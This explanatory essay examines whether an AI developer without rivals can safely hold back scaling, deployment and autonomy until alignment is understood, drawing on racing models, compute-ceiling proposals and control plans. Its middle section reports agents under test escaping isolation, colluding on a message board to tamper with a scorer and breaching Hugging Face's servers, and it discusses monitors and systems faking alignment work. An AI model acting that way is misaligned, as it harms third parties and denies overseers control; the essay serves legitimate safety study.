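# Staying safe by waiting: whether an AI developer without rivals can hold back until alignment is understood

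## The argument that a developer without rivals can wait

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Most of the difficulty is in doing this when the system is more capable than they are. A company that trains a chatbot can read its answers, mark down the bad ones and train it again, because people can still usually tell a good answer from a bad one. Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, would outperform the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, so the people training it would often be unable to judge its work.

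Nobody yet knows a method that would work on such a system. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on large AI models, sorts the attempts into two groups. Scalable oversight tries to give a weaker supervisor enough help to judge a stronger system, and most of this work relies on the fact that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong system on a weak supervisor's judgements, in the hope that it will learn what the supervisor meant without copying the mistakes. The survey concludes that both have limits. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), oversight techniques such as giving the overseer more computing power or having two strong systems debate each other might not scale to superhuman systems. Where the overseer is itself an AI, another gap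 is that nobody has verified its alignment.

People who build the most capable systems describe their position in much the same way. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and published the essay *An Alien Mind* in September 2026. According to an account by the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, *RSI Has Really Arrived* (2026), he sees two current ways of giving a model good values and a weakness in each. Developers can reward good conduct during training, but the lesson holds only for situations that the training covered. Or they can build on the sense of right and wrong that a model absorbs from human writing, which gives way when they push the model very hard to solve difficult problems. There is no satisfactory theory of how such training carries over to new cases. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail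 humans* quotes his verdict that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Scaling means training more capable systems, with more computing power or better methods.)

### What a budget can buy

Safety is often discussed as a burden on developers, usually called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, defines it as the extra money, developer time or computing power that an aligned system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned alternative. At one extreme the tax is zero, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the other, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. The actual tax is presumably somewhere between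 these extremes. The entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses: developers can become willing to accept the tax, or they can do research that lowers it.

Both responses make sense if somebody already has a safety method and using it takes extra resources. Suppose that a known procedure would make a system safe but require a third more computing power and six months of testing. A rich and patient developer would use it, while a poor or hurried one might not, so a larger budget would make the outcome safer. If no procedure exists, the developer can still spend money on researchers and experiments, and probably should. But that money would fund a search for a procedure, and nobody can tell the developer how much the search will cost or when it will succeed.

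The developer may also fail to recognise which research findings it can trust. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines the plan of handing alignment research to AI agents, the most obvious way to turn a very large budget into a lot of research. Much of that research consists of fuzzy tasks, where a human reader's approval does not show that the work is correct. If many agents make the same undetected error, or if people combine their findings badly, the safety assessment will be overconfident, and the developer may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

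This is the knowledge problem. It applies to a developer with unlimited funds and excellent intentions, because neither of those is a method.

A natural reply is that a developer that does not know how to do a dangerous thing safely can leave it undone. Until it understands how, it can refuse to train larger systems, release the ones it has, or let them act without supervision. Developers that face competition already promise a little of this. *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, reproduces his commitment that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he adds that broader interventions are required. Such promises are hard to rely on because, according to a joint statement of July 2026 that the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in his newsletter, every company and every country is under "intense competitive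 pressure" not to slow down alone. On this argument, a developer without competitors would not face that pressure.

### The lone team in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalises the part of the reply that concerns competition. It models AI development as a race among *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

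When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, where *e* is the level of enmity, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n* when *n* teams are evenly placed. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain equals the added risk, at *s* = μ/(*en*), unless μ is at least *en*, in which case they don't lower it at all. With full enmity and μ = 1, two teams each settle on *s* = 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams each settle on *s* = 1/5, and the probability is 80%.

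Armstrong and colleagues do not work out the case of a single team, but it follows at once from the payoffs. A lone team wins whatever it does. Precautions cost it nothing, its expected utility is simply *s*, and it chooses *s* = 1. (Putting *n* = 1 into the formula above does not give this result, because the formula counts a gain from beating somebody.)

A lead over rivals also lets a developer be safer, and a larger lead allows more safety. Suppose the teams can see one another's capabilities, and the leader has safety level *s* and is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must lower its own safety to *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth *s* − Δ to it, and conceding is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up concedes when these are equal, so the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.25 allows safety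 of 0.5, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows total safety.

This argument depends on the model's assumption that any team can choose total safety (*s* = 1) if it accepts the loss of speed. Safety in the model is therefore only a matter of the alignment tax. The knowledge problem is that nobody yet knows how to reach *s* = 1, however slowly they are willing to go. Suppose the best known precautions would give *s* = 0.6. A lone team that adopts all of them and builds its AI still runs a 40% risk of disaster. The model gives it no way to lower that risk, since every game ends with some team building. Armstrong and colleagues' result shows that a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on the precautions it knows, but not that those precautions are enough. The reply needs an option they did not include, which is to build nothing now and build later, when the best attainable *s* has risen.

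The assumption has both serious defenders and critics. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risks depends on how people build AI, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe building was impossible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but he thinks even the best current standards are woefully inadequate for what is coming. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and says the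 field does not know how to ensure that smarter-than-human systems have goals compatible with human survival. If Amodei is right, the lone team can choose *s* = 1, at least approximately. But that choice is not yet available if MIRI's team is right, and the lone team's only safe option is to wait.

### Restraint by one and restraint by many

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes on alignment in his own name, offers a fuller vocabulary for waiting in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025). He describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation tracks where the range ends and where the next step would land, and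 capability restraint holds development back whenever that step would land outside. Carlsmith compares this to a party exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that give off poison gas if anything touches them. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

In these terms, the reply relies on restraint to make up for missing safety progress. A developer that can't yet build superintelligent agents safely can still hold off building them. Carlsmith accepts that a civilisation that never builds such agents avoids the alignment problem altogether. He calls this outcome "costly non-failure" because it gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. The reply is more ambitious because it also counts on alignment being understood eventually.

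In a later essay of the same series, Carlsmith separates individual restraint, which one actor can exercise alone, from collective restraint, in which several slow down by arrangement with each other or under an outside authority. Individual restraint can mean burning a lead, where a developer far enough ahead uses its advantage to do safety work without falling behind, or dropping out of the race and letting the others pass. A single cautious developer can do either, but burning a lead gains it only as much time as it was ahead, and dropping out leaves the remaining racers as dangerous as before. Collective restraint avoids both limits, but requires getting the others to agree or making them comply.

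Waiting may sacrifice less than people assume, which Carlsmith illustrates with a hypothetical example of two countries, A and B. If A builds superintelligence and B does not, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order on A's terms. If B gets there first, the chances are 60% for extinction and 40% for an order on B's terms. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is 10%, and the order that follows is somewhere between A's terms and B's.

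If B is going to rush, A should rush too, because arriving first lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and gives A the better world if things go well. If B waits, however, rushing adds forty percentage points to that risk, and A gains only a more favourable order if anyone survives. Carlsmith leaves the value of these orders open. If A values extinction at 0 and an A-led order at 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5 to A, and waiting together is worth 0.9 times the value A places on the in-between order. A therefore does better to wait if it values that order above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

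This is a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by deserting if the other deserts. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by deserting, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the difference matters in practice, because in a stag hunt a country that assumes the worst of its opponent can bring about the outcome it fears. Still, a bad enough relationship turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If A thinks a B-led order is no better than extinction and values the in-between order at the midpoint, 0.5, then waiting is worth only 0.45 and A rushes even if B has stopped. Carlsmith also points out that a government that does not believe in the danger will rush in any case.

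A developer with no rivals gets a world on its own terms whether or not it waits, so it compares 0.9 for waiting, minus any loss from the delay, with 0.5 for going ahead. On those figures it should clearly wait. But the 10% risk that remains after waiting is an assumption, as total safety is in the racing model. Carlsmith assumes that going slower can meaningfully reduce risk. If the risk of extinction stayed at 50%, the developer would gain nothing by waiting, because it would face the same gamble later.

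### Three ways of having no rivals

So far, the developer has been assumed to have no rivals. It could reach that position through a long lead, a merger or an enforced agreement, and these would give it different amounts of time to wait.

A developer with a long lead has competitors, but they cannot catch up during the wait. Whether a lead is long enough depends on how long the wait must be, and estimates differ widely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answers that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over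 China is much shorter than that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* allows for a wait of decades. A two-year lead might therefore be enough for Amodei, but on Lifland's view it would run out with most of the work undone. Trying to gain such a lead could also involve an arms race, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists among the drawbacks of a US National Project, in which the American government races ahead to gain control over AI development worldwide.

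A developer can eliminate its rivals by merging with them. Armstrong and colleagues call encouraging groups to merge the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, and they also suggest joint projects to reduce enmity. If every team in their model merged, the race would end. Waiting would no longer shrink the project's lead, though the former competitors within it may disagree about when to stop waiting.

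An enforced agreement would leave the separate developers in place but hold them all to a common rule. The MIRI team prefers this kind of approach. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. They would later use it to halt development worldwide until there is "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but he also wants companies in democratic countries, and then governments generally, to coordinate on a slower pace, so that no one loses their commercial position, and the United States does not lose its lead, by being cautious. In principle, an agreement can last as long as necessary if the parties keep to it.

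### The argument in six premises

The reply can be stated as an argument that a developer without rivals can stay safe by holding back until it knows how to align superhuman AI. The argument needs the following premises.

1. Waiting gives no competitor an advantage over the developer.
2. Some set of refusals (to scale, to deploy, to let systems act on their own) keeps the danger low without any solution to alignment.
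3. The developer keeps to those refusals for as long as the wait lasts.
4. Nobody else reaches the same capability in the meantime.
5. Partners, publics and governments tolerate the wait.
6. Understanding of alignment improves fast enough to justify what the wait costs.

The first premise holds almost by definition when a developer has no rivals. A merged project satisfies it outright, an enforced agreement does so while it holds, and a long lead does so until the developer has used it up. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki gives the strongest argument he can see for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, which is that the world will need defensive systems against the dangers that other AI poses. A developer alone at the frontier has no rival's superintelligence to defend against, so it mostly lacks that reason to hurry.

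The developer would regain its reason not to wait if the fourth premise failed. That premise is similar to the first but broader. The first excludes only organisations that compete with the developer and might gain from its pause. The fourth excludes anyone, including a thief with a copy of the trained system, or a small group that joins no race and starts work years later with cheaper methods. A developer can therefore have no serious competitor today and still find that someone else has built what it chose not to build.

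The absence of rivals gives even less support to the remaining premises. Competition is one reason a developer might scale too early, but a developer without rivals could still refuse the wrong things or fail to keep refusing. The second premise is that ignorance about alignment need not be dangerous in the meantime, and the sixth is that this ignorance will end. The two are independent. If only the second were true, the developer would be safe for as long as it refused but would have no prospect of ever going further, which is Carlsmith's costly non-failure. If only the sixth were true, alignment would eventually be understood, but the developer might not stay safe long enough to use that understanding.

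## What is declined: scaling, deployment and autonomy

A developer that waits can refuse to scale its models, deploy them or grant them autonomy, and each refusal leaves a different danger in place.

A developer that refuses to scale sets a capability ceiling, a limit on capability or training compute, and trains no system above it. The refusal has to cover better training methods as well as more chips, since either can produce a more capable system. A developer that refuses to deploy does not put a trained system to use. Deployment can be external, when customers or the public get access, or internal, when the developer's own staff use the system to write software or run experiments. A developer that refuses autonomy lets a system act over long periods, with tools and permissions, only if a person approves each step.

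Creating a more capable system is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. This is called step hazard. Keeping and using a system of a given capability also carries some danger every month, called state hazard. Someone crossing a frozen lake faces step hazard each time she moves onto untested ice, and state hazard for as long as she is on the ice.

A developer that stops scaling ends the step hazard, because it creates no new systems. But it keeps its existing systems, and their state hazard accumulates for as long as it waits. Declining to deploy these systems or give them autonomy can lower that hazard, because fewer people depend on them and they have fewer chances to act.

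### Where to put the ceiling

A developer that refuses to scale past some limit gives up whatever more capable systems would have done, possibly including helping with alignment research. How much it loses depends on how high it sets the limit.

MIRI's technical governance team would put the ceiling very low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence. The ceiling applies to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a system. These are the individual sums and multiplications that a computer performs. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost 32 years to complete 10²⁴ of them, while ten thousand such processors, working together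 with no loss of efficiency, would finish in a little over a day. Training at the frontier therefore takes thousands of specialised and expensive chips, which inspectors might be able to count.

Under the draft, nobody may train a system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs the coalition's approval and the coalition monitors the run. Runs below 10²² require neither approval nor monitoring. The 10²⁴ limit is lower than the training compute of some models that people already use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A developer could not lawfully repeat either run, although both models could stay in use.

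Scher and colleagues set the threshold so low mainly because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and a threshold set too high could be disastrous. They also expect the same amount of computation to produce more capability each year. On past trends, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three annually. If that continued for two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods.

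Scher and colleagues insist on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system. A limit on training does nothing about a finished system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or one that could automate much of AI research. Governments would then have to control the running of AI too, which they expect to require more invasive measures. The low ceiling on training is thus meant to stop development while the state hazard is still small. Scher and colleagues admit that it forgoes beneficial capabilities.

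The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets a far higher ceiling. The scenario recommends a course for the American and Chinese governments, called Plan A, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, gives the timetable. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems in monitored data centres, under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the companies pause, with systems at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and huge numbers of these systems work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are fully aligned, they give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Development of superintelligence resumes soon afterwards. The post attributes this quick resumption to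 "narrative flow", and supports waiting until 2100 if the systems, by then trustworthy, say they need that long.

During the pause, Plan A relies on control, which means preventing a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. The systems run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and refer anything suspicious to people. The post concedes that none of this would contain a true superintelligence, so the ceiling is roughly the highest capability level at which the plan's supporters expect these safeguards to work.

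A developer takes no further steps under the MIRI draft, but under Plan A it takes several, each with its own step hazard, and then spends years alongside perhaps billions of systems as able as the best human minds. Its state hazard is presumably higher too. In return, it gets an enormous research workforce. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is a good exchange, because the first human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and the more capable ones that could solve it would be more dangerous to create. Plan A's writers are not sure either. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them says that a longer halt, which they call Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A".

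Much of the case for the higher ceiling depends on what other people might do. Astral Codex Ten's main reasons for not going more slowly are that the treaty would eventually collapse, that a hidden project could catch up, and that improving technology would make dangerous systems easier to build in secret. A developer secure against all three would have much less reason to scale to top-human level before pausing.

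Breakout time gives another way to choose a ceiling. In nuclear diplomacy, this is the time a country would need to make a bomb if it broke its commitments. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep it at a year or more. Scher and colleagues worry about the equivalent for AI, since a country that already had the chips might build superintelligence before others could intervene. A country that had to build the chips and factories first might need a decade or more.

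To turn this into a ceiling, a regulator would estimate the breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to build gravely dangerous systems starting from the best permitted ones. It would then permit only systems that leave a breakout time of, say, two or three years. If the true figure turned out to be one year, governments would still have some time to notice and react. For a lone developer, the breakout could come from a thief or a faction of its own staff, not only from a foreign state.

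This rule can forbid harmless systems. AI systems help build their successors, so the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous system would probably take less time than the fifth before it, and a harmless system might still be too close to a dangerous one. The regulator could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker systems or fewer chips. If a more efficient training method leaked, the regulator would have to tighten one of these limits again, perhaps by ordering the deletion of systems it had previously allowed. By this standard, the right limit on capability may already be below the best existing systems.

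### Harm from a system nobody has released

A developer that refuses external deployment prevents outsiders from misusing the system through authorized access, for instance to plan cyberattacks or design biological weapons. It also keeps a possibly misaligned system out of its customers' affairs. But the developer loses revenue, the public can't use the system, and nobody learns how it behaves outside the laboratory. The developer's staff will still normally run the system, if only to find out what it can do.

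An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 happened during such a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was evaluating several models on cybersecurity tasks, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before deployment. The models ran as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with software tools. They got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release publicly.

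For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The Redwood member, Greenblatt (2026), published a summary under the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

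According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, but did not affect OpenAI's customer data. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's scorer lacked the check they were trying to defeat. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, so their training had instilled some good conduct, but not enough to stop the other seven hundred.

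On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI connected its own agents to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board.

Some of the evidence is reassuring for a developer that plans to keep its systems unreleased. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards of its released products to these tests. It later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during this kind of test, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.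 If so, the danger came largely from lax practice, and stricter practice would make an unreleased system much safer.

But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so their success on this incident may be weak evidence of how they would do on an unfamiliar one. The outside investigators could not resolve this because their agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI also treated the episode as more than a procedural lapse, calling it a "warning shot" and pausing some of its training.

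The refusal to deploy therefore has to cover internal use as well as public release. At the limit, the developer would never run the system. This would protect the developer from the system's own actions, but not from thieves who might copy it. The developer would also learn nothing from having built the system and could not use it for alignment research. Most developers would want to run such a system under safeguards, and would then depend on those safeguards. If they did not intend to run it, they would do better not to train it.

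### Tools and agents

The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked for days without human approval. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that the incident was mainly the work of agents that used an extraordinary amount of reasoning. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. If a person had had to approve every step, they would presumably have stopped an agent from entering another company's servers.

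Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes the broader case for restricting autonomy. He describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). When he wrote in March 2025, AI systems could be highly capable but narrow, general but constantly supervised, or autonomous but limited in scope. Aguirre argues that people are so effective because they combine all three properties, and that the same combination would therefore let machines replace people wholesale. Such a system would also be very hard to control, because AI systems learn how to reach a goal without being told how, and people cannot reliably predict what they will do.

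Aguirre would have developers build "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable as long as it does not combine high levels of all three properties. A self-driving car, for example, has much autonomy but little generality, and Scher and colleagues' draft explicitly allows it. Aguirre expects Tool AI to transform medicine, science and education, and expects people to be able to govern its risks as they do those of other powerful technologies. To push developers in this direction, he proposes strict liability for harm from systems that combine the three properties, protection from that liability for more limited systems, and caps on the computation used to train and run AI.

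Refusing to give an AI system autonomy leaves some dangers in place. A system that only answers questions can still help a malicious user, give bad advice or persuade its supervisor to approve a harmful step. The more its abilities exceed the supervisor's, the less protection that approval provides.

The usual objection to tool AI is that people keep finding agents more useful. Someone who has to read and approve every step of a long task saves much less time than someone who can hand the whole task over. Aguirre himself reports that the major companies were investing vast resources in autonomous systems and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". He describes the commercial prize for automating human labour as a significant fraction of the world's 100 trillion dollars of annual output, and companies would capture less of that with a tool that needs an attentive operator.

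A developer without rivals can forgo that money, at least for a time. But it would still find agents useful, especially for the alignment research that is supposed to end the wait. Suppose a billion systems work on the problem, as in Plan A, each system asks for one approval an hour, and a reviewer needs a minute to decide. The project would need almost 17 million reviewers on duty at any moment. In practice, the developer would have to let the systems work unsupervised for long stretches or have other AIs supervise them, as in Plan A. Insisting on human approval throughout would be safer, but it would make the research many times slower.

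Refusing autonomy is also easy to reverse. If a system is general and intelligent, somebody can turn it into an agent by writing a program that carries out whatever it proposes and reports the results back to it. So the refusal holds only while the developer controls how people run its systems. Limits on generality are harder to undo this way, because the same program applied to a system that only designs proteins produces an agent that only designs proteins. But a developer that gave up generality would lose much of what makes current systems valuable.

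### Choosing a ceiling before knowing where danger begins

The argument is hardest to make for a developer that cannot measure danger. It has to choose a ceiling without knowing at what level its systems become dangerous, and if it sets the ceiling too high, it may find out only by building a dangerous system.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers can quantify risk from historical data and known ways of failing. Advanced AI has no comparable record, and some of its failures may be fundamentally unpredictable. Tests for dangerous capabilities find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. The paper therefore favours limits on training compute. It acknowledges that compute is only a proxy for risk, but a regulator can measure compute objectively and limit it before the system exists.

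Because better methods make any fixed limit on computation obsolete, they would have an expert panel revise it regularly. They suggest that the panel could track broad tests of ability and might, for example, halve the limit if a new model matched the previous best with half the computation. They would add a substantial safety margin until the science of testing improves. Revising the limit would keep the ceiling at about the same level of capability as methods advance, but it would not show whether that level was safe to begin with.

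Scher and colleagues also note that newer models gain ability by doing more computation while they work on a problem, which a limit on training compute does not capture. The Hugging Face agents seem to be an example, since the ones that drove the incident used so much reasoning. The research model behind most of the activity was comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which by Greenblatt's estimate accounted for only about 5% of it. This suggests that size alone is a poor guide to how a model behaves, though the comparison is weak without knowing how many agents of each model were running.

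Suppose the next, more capable system would bring a benefit *B*, but there is a probability *p* that it lies beyond the point where danger begins, in which case the expected loss is *L*. Building it is worthwhile only if *B* is greater than *pL*. If the loss would be a thousand times the benefit, *p* must be below 0.1%. A developer that cannot measure danger has no good grounds for such a low figure, so it should not build the system.

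This reasoning may rule out too much, because a cautious developer could have used it against every earlier generation of AI models, and none of them caused a catastrophe. Past success is some evidence that the next step will also go well. But Scher and colleagues expect the toughest alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a long run of safe steps is little evidence that the step to those levels will be safe, because the earlier systems could not have caused an irreversible disaster whatever their goals were.

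For scaling, not knowing exactly where danger begins does not refute the premise that refusals can keep the danger low. A developer can still stop well short of that point, most surely by setting a ceiling near or below existing systems. It then gives up the benefits of every safe system between the ceiling and the point where danger begins. Under Plan A, it would recover some of those benefits but would have to trust its guards and monitors to contain systems that nobody has yet built.

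A low ceiling is harder to defend if existing systems are already dangerous. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their agreement would preserve access to "current, safe AI applications". The following summer, OpenAI concluded that, without sufficient safeguards, its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. The damage was limited, so the incident does not show that those models could cause a catastrophe. But a developer that stopped scaling that summer would have kept them and their state hazard. If that hazard proved too high, the developer would have to severely restrict the models' use or delete them. It would have to recognise that need using the same imperfect tests that led it to choose a low ceiling.

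## Whether understanding improves while capability stands still

A developer without rivals gains from waiting only if its understanding of alignment improves in the meantime. Refusing to scale could prevent that, because its researchers cannot study the more capable systems it declines to build.

### Learning from the models that exist

Engineers seldom get a complex system right at the first attempt, and critics of an AI pause argued in 2023 that alignment researchers, like other engineers, have to build systems, find out what goes wrong and fix it. A pause at that time would have confined researchers to OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model then available, and weaker models, which the critics thought developers could already align fairly well. The critics also pointed to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on and worked mainly on theory.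 They thought much of this theory had proved irrelevant to later language models.

The Hugging Face incident gives the objection some support, because researchers with only GPT-4 to study would hardly have seen hundreds of agents cooperate on an attack. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) accept the general point in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic. They write that some failures have no tests yet because they are new in the most capable models or were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to bother testing for them. Other failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days.

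The usual reply is that researchers are far from understanding the models they already have. They could experiment on these models to look for a theory of how training carries over to new cases, which Pachocki finds missing. Even familiar faults persist. Chen and colleagues used an automated audit to check Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for ten of them, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The released model scored 72% after all of the company's alignment training, so a developer that had stopped at this model would still have had plenty to study.

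Findings from these models also have to hold for stronger ones. Chen and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because training methods that reduced a fault in a small model also reduced it in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But a superhuman system would differ from today's models in more than size, and a method that succeeds when people can judge a model's work may fail when they can't.

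Carlsmith would partly avoid the dispute by replacing a single long pause with restraint at every level of capability. Developers could take each step once they met the safety standard for it, so researchers would get stronger models to study from time to time. But each new model would carry its own step hazard, which the developer would be accepting partly to learn about risk. Carlsmith also expects the first years of extra time to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easy discoveries first. If so, learning at a fixed ceiling would slow as the wait went on.

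### Who would do the research

If the developer relied only on human researchers, it would not have to trust any AI system with the work, and it could keep its capability ceiling low and its state hazard small. The main objection is that there are too few human researchers and they work too slowly. Carlsmith thinks they would need a very long time to solve harder versions of the alignment problem, though he gives no date, and MIRI's technical governance team allows for a wait of decades. Carlsmith doubts that governments could keep up a ban for that long. A developer secure against rivals could wait longer than those governments, but it would still bear the hazard and losses of each extra year.

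Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that time alone would be enough. As Carlsmith describes their position, alignment needs researchers smarter than humanity's current geniuses. The two would therefore use the wait to enhance human intelligence, so that the enhanced people could work on alignment.

Carlsmith expects any biological version of this plan to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to find a technique that works and create the enhanced people, who would then work on alignment at the speed of a biological brain. AI could speed up the search for a technique but not the enhanced people's thinking. Whole brain emulation might avoid this limit by copying a brain's working structure into software accurately enough to preserve the person's abilities and motives. Emulated researchers could run fast and in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still quite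 far away, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large increase in effort might bring it closer.

Enhancement might also reproduce the problem it is meant to solve. A much more intelligent person may seek power for some of the same reasons an AI might, and might not share other people's values. And unless the developer gives up on advanced AI altogether, the enhanced researchers will probably have to experiment on real AI systems eventually. Like today's researchers, they would then need safe systems to work on and a way to tell when it was safe to proceed.

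Plan A gives alignment research to AI systems held at about the level of the best human experts. Astral Codex Ten puts this stage at about ten years, although the scenario's own pause runs only from 2035 to 2040. The plan is attractive because, once people could trust the systems, they could put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In the best case, the systems would replace today's kind of AI with a more mathematical kind, whose good behaviour people could prove.

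It is hard to reach the point where AI systems can be trusted with alignment research, because a misaligned system might fake the work or recommend a flawed method that suited its own aims. Plan A starts with systems that are only partly trustworthy, keeps them under guard, and uses whatever good work they produce to make the next ones more reliable. Researchers would also deliberately build some misaligned systems, under strict controls, to study how they behave. Astral Codex Ten is hopeful because misalignment may get worse gradually as capability rises, in which case human-level systems might not yet be wholly adversarial.

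Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind Plan A, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts the plan, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast with him. Some of that risk may come from causes other than failed alignment research.

Carlsmith also favours automated research. He thinks developers can plausibly make automated researchers safe and effective, and that this would take less time than emulating brains, which depends on slow laboratory work. Human researchers can work under a very low ceiling on AI capability, but automated researchers have to be capable enough to make discoveries, and the developer has to keep them running throughout the wait.

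### An experiment with automated researchers

Chen and colleagues' study gives an idea of what AI researchers can already do. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten alignment failures in small, openly available models. The failures included deception, excessive agreement with users, obeying disguised harmful requests, revealing private information and exploiting loopholes in a task.

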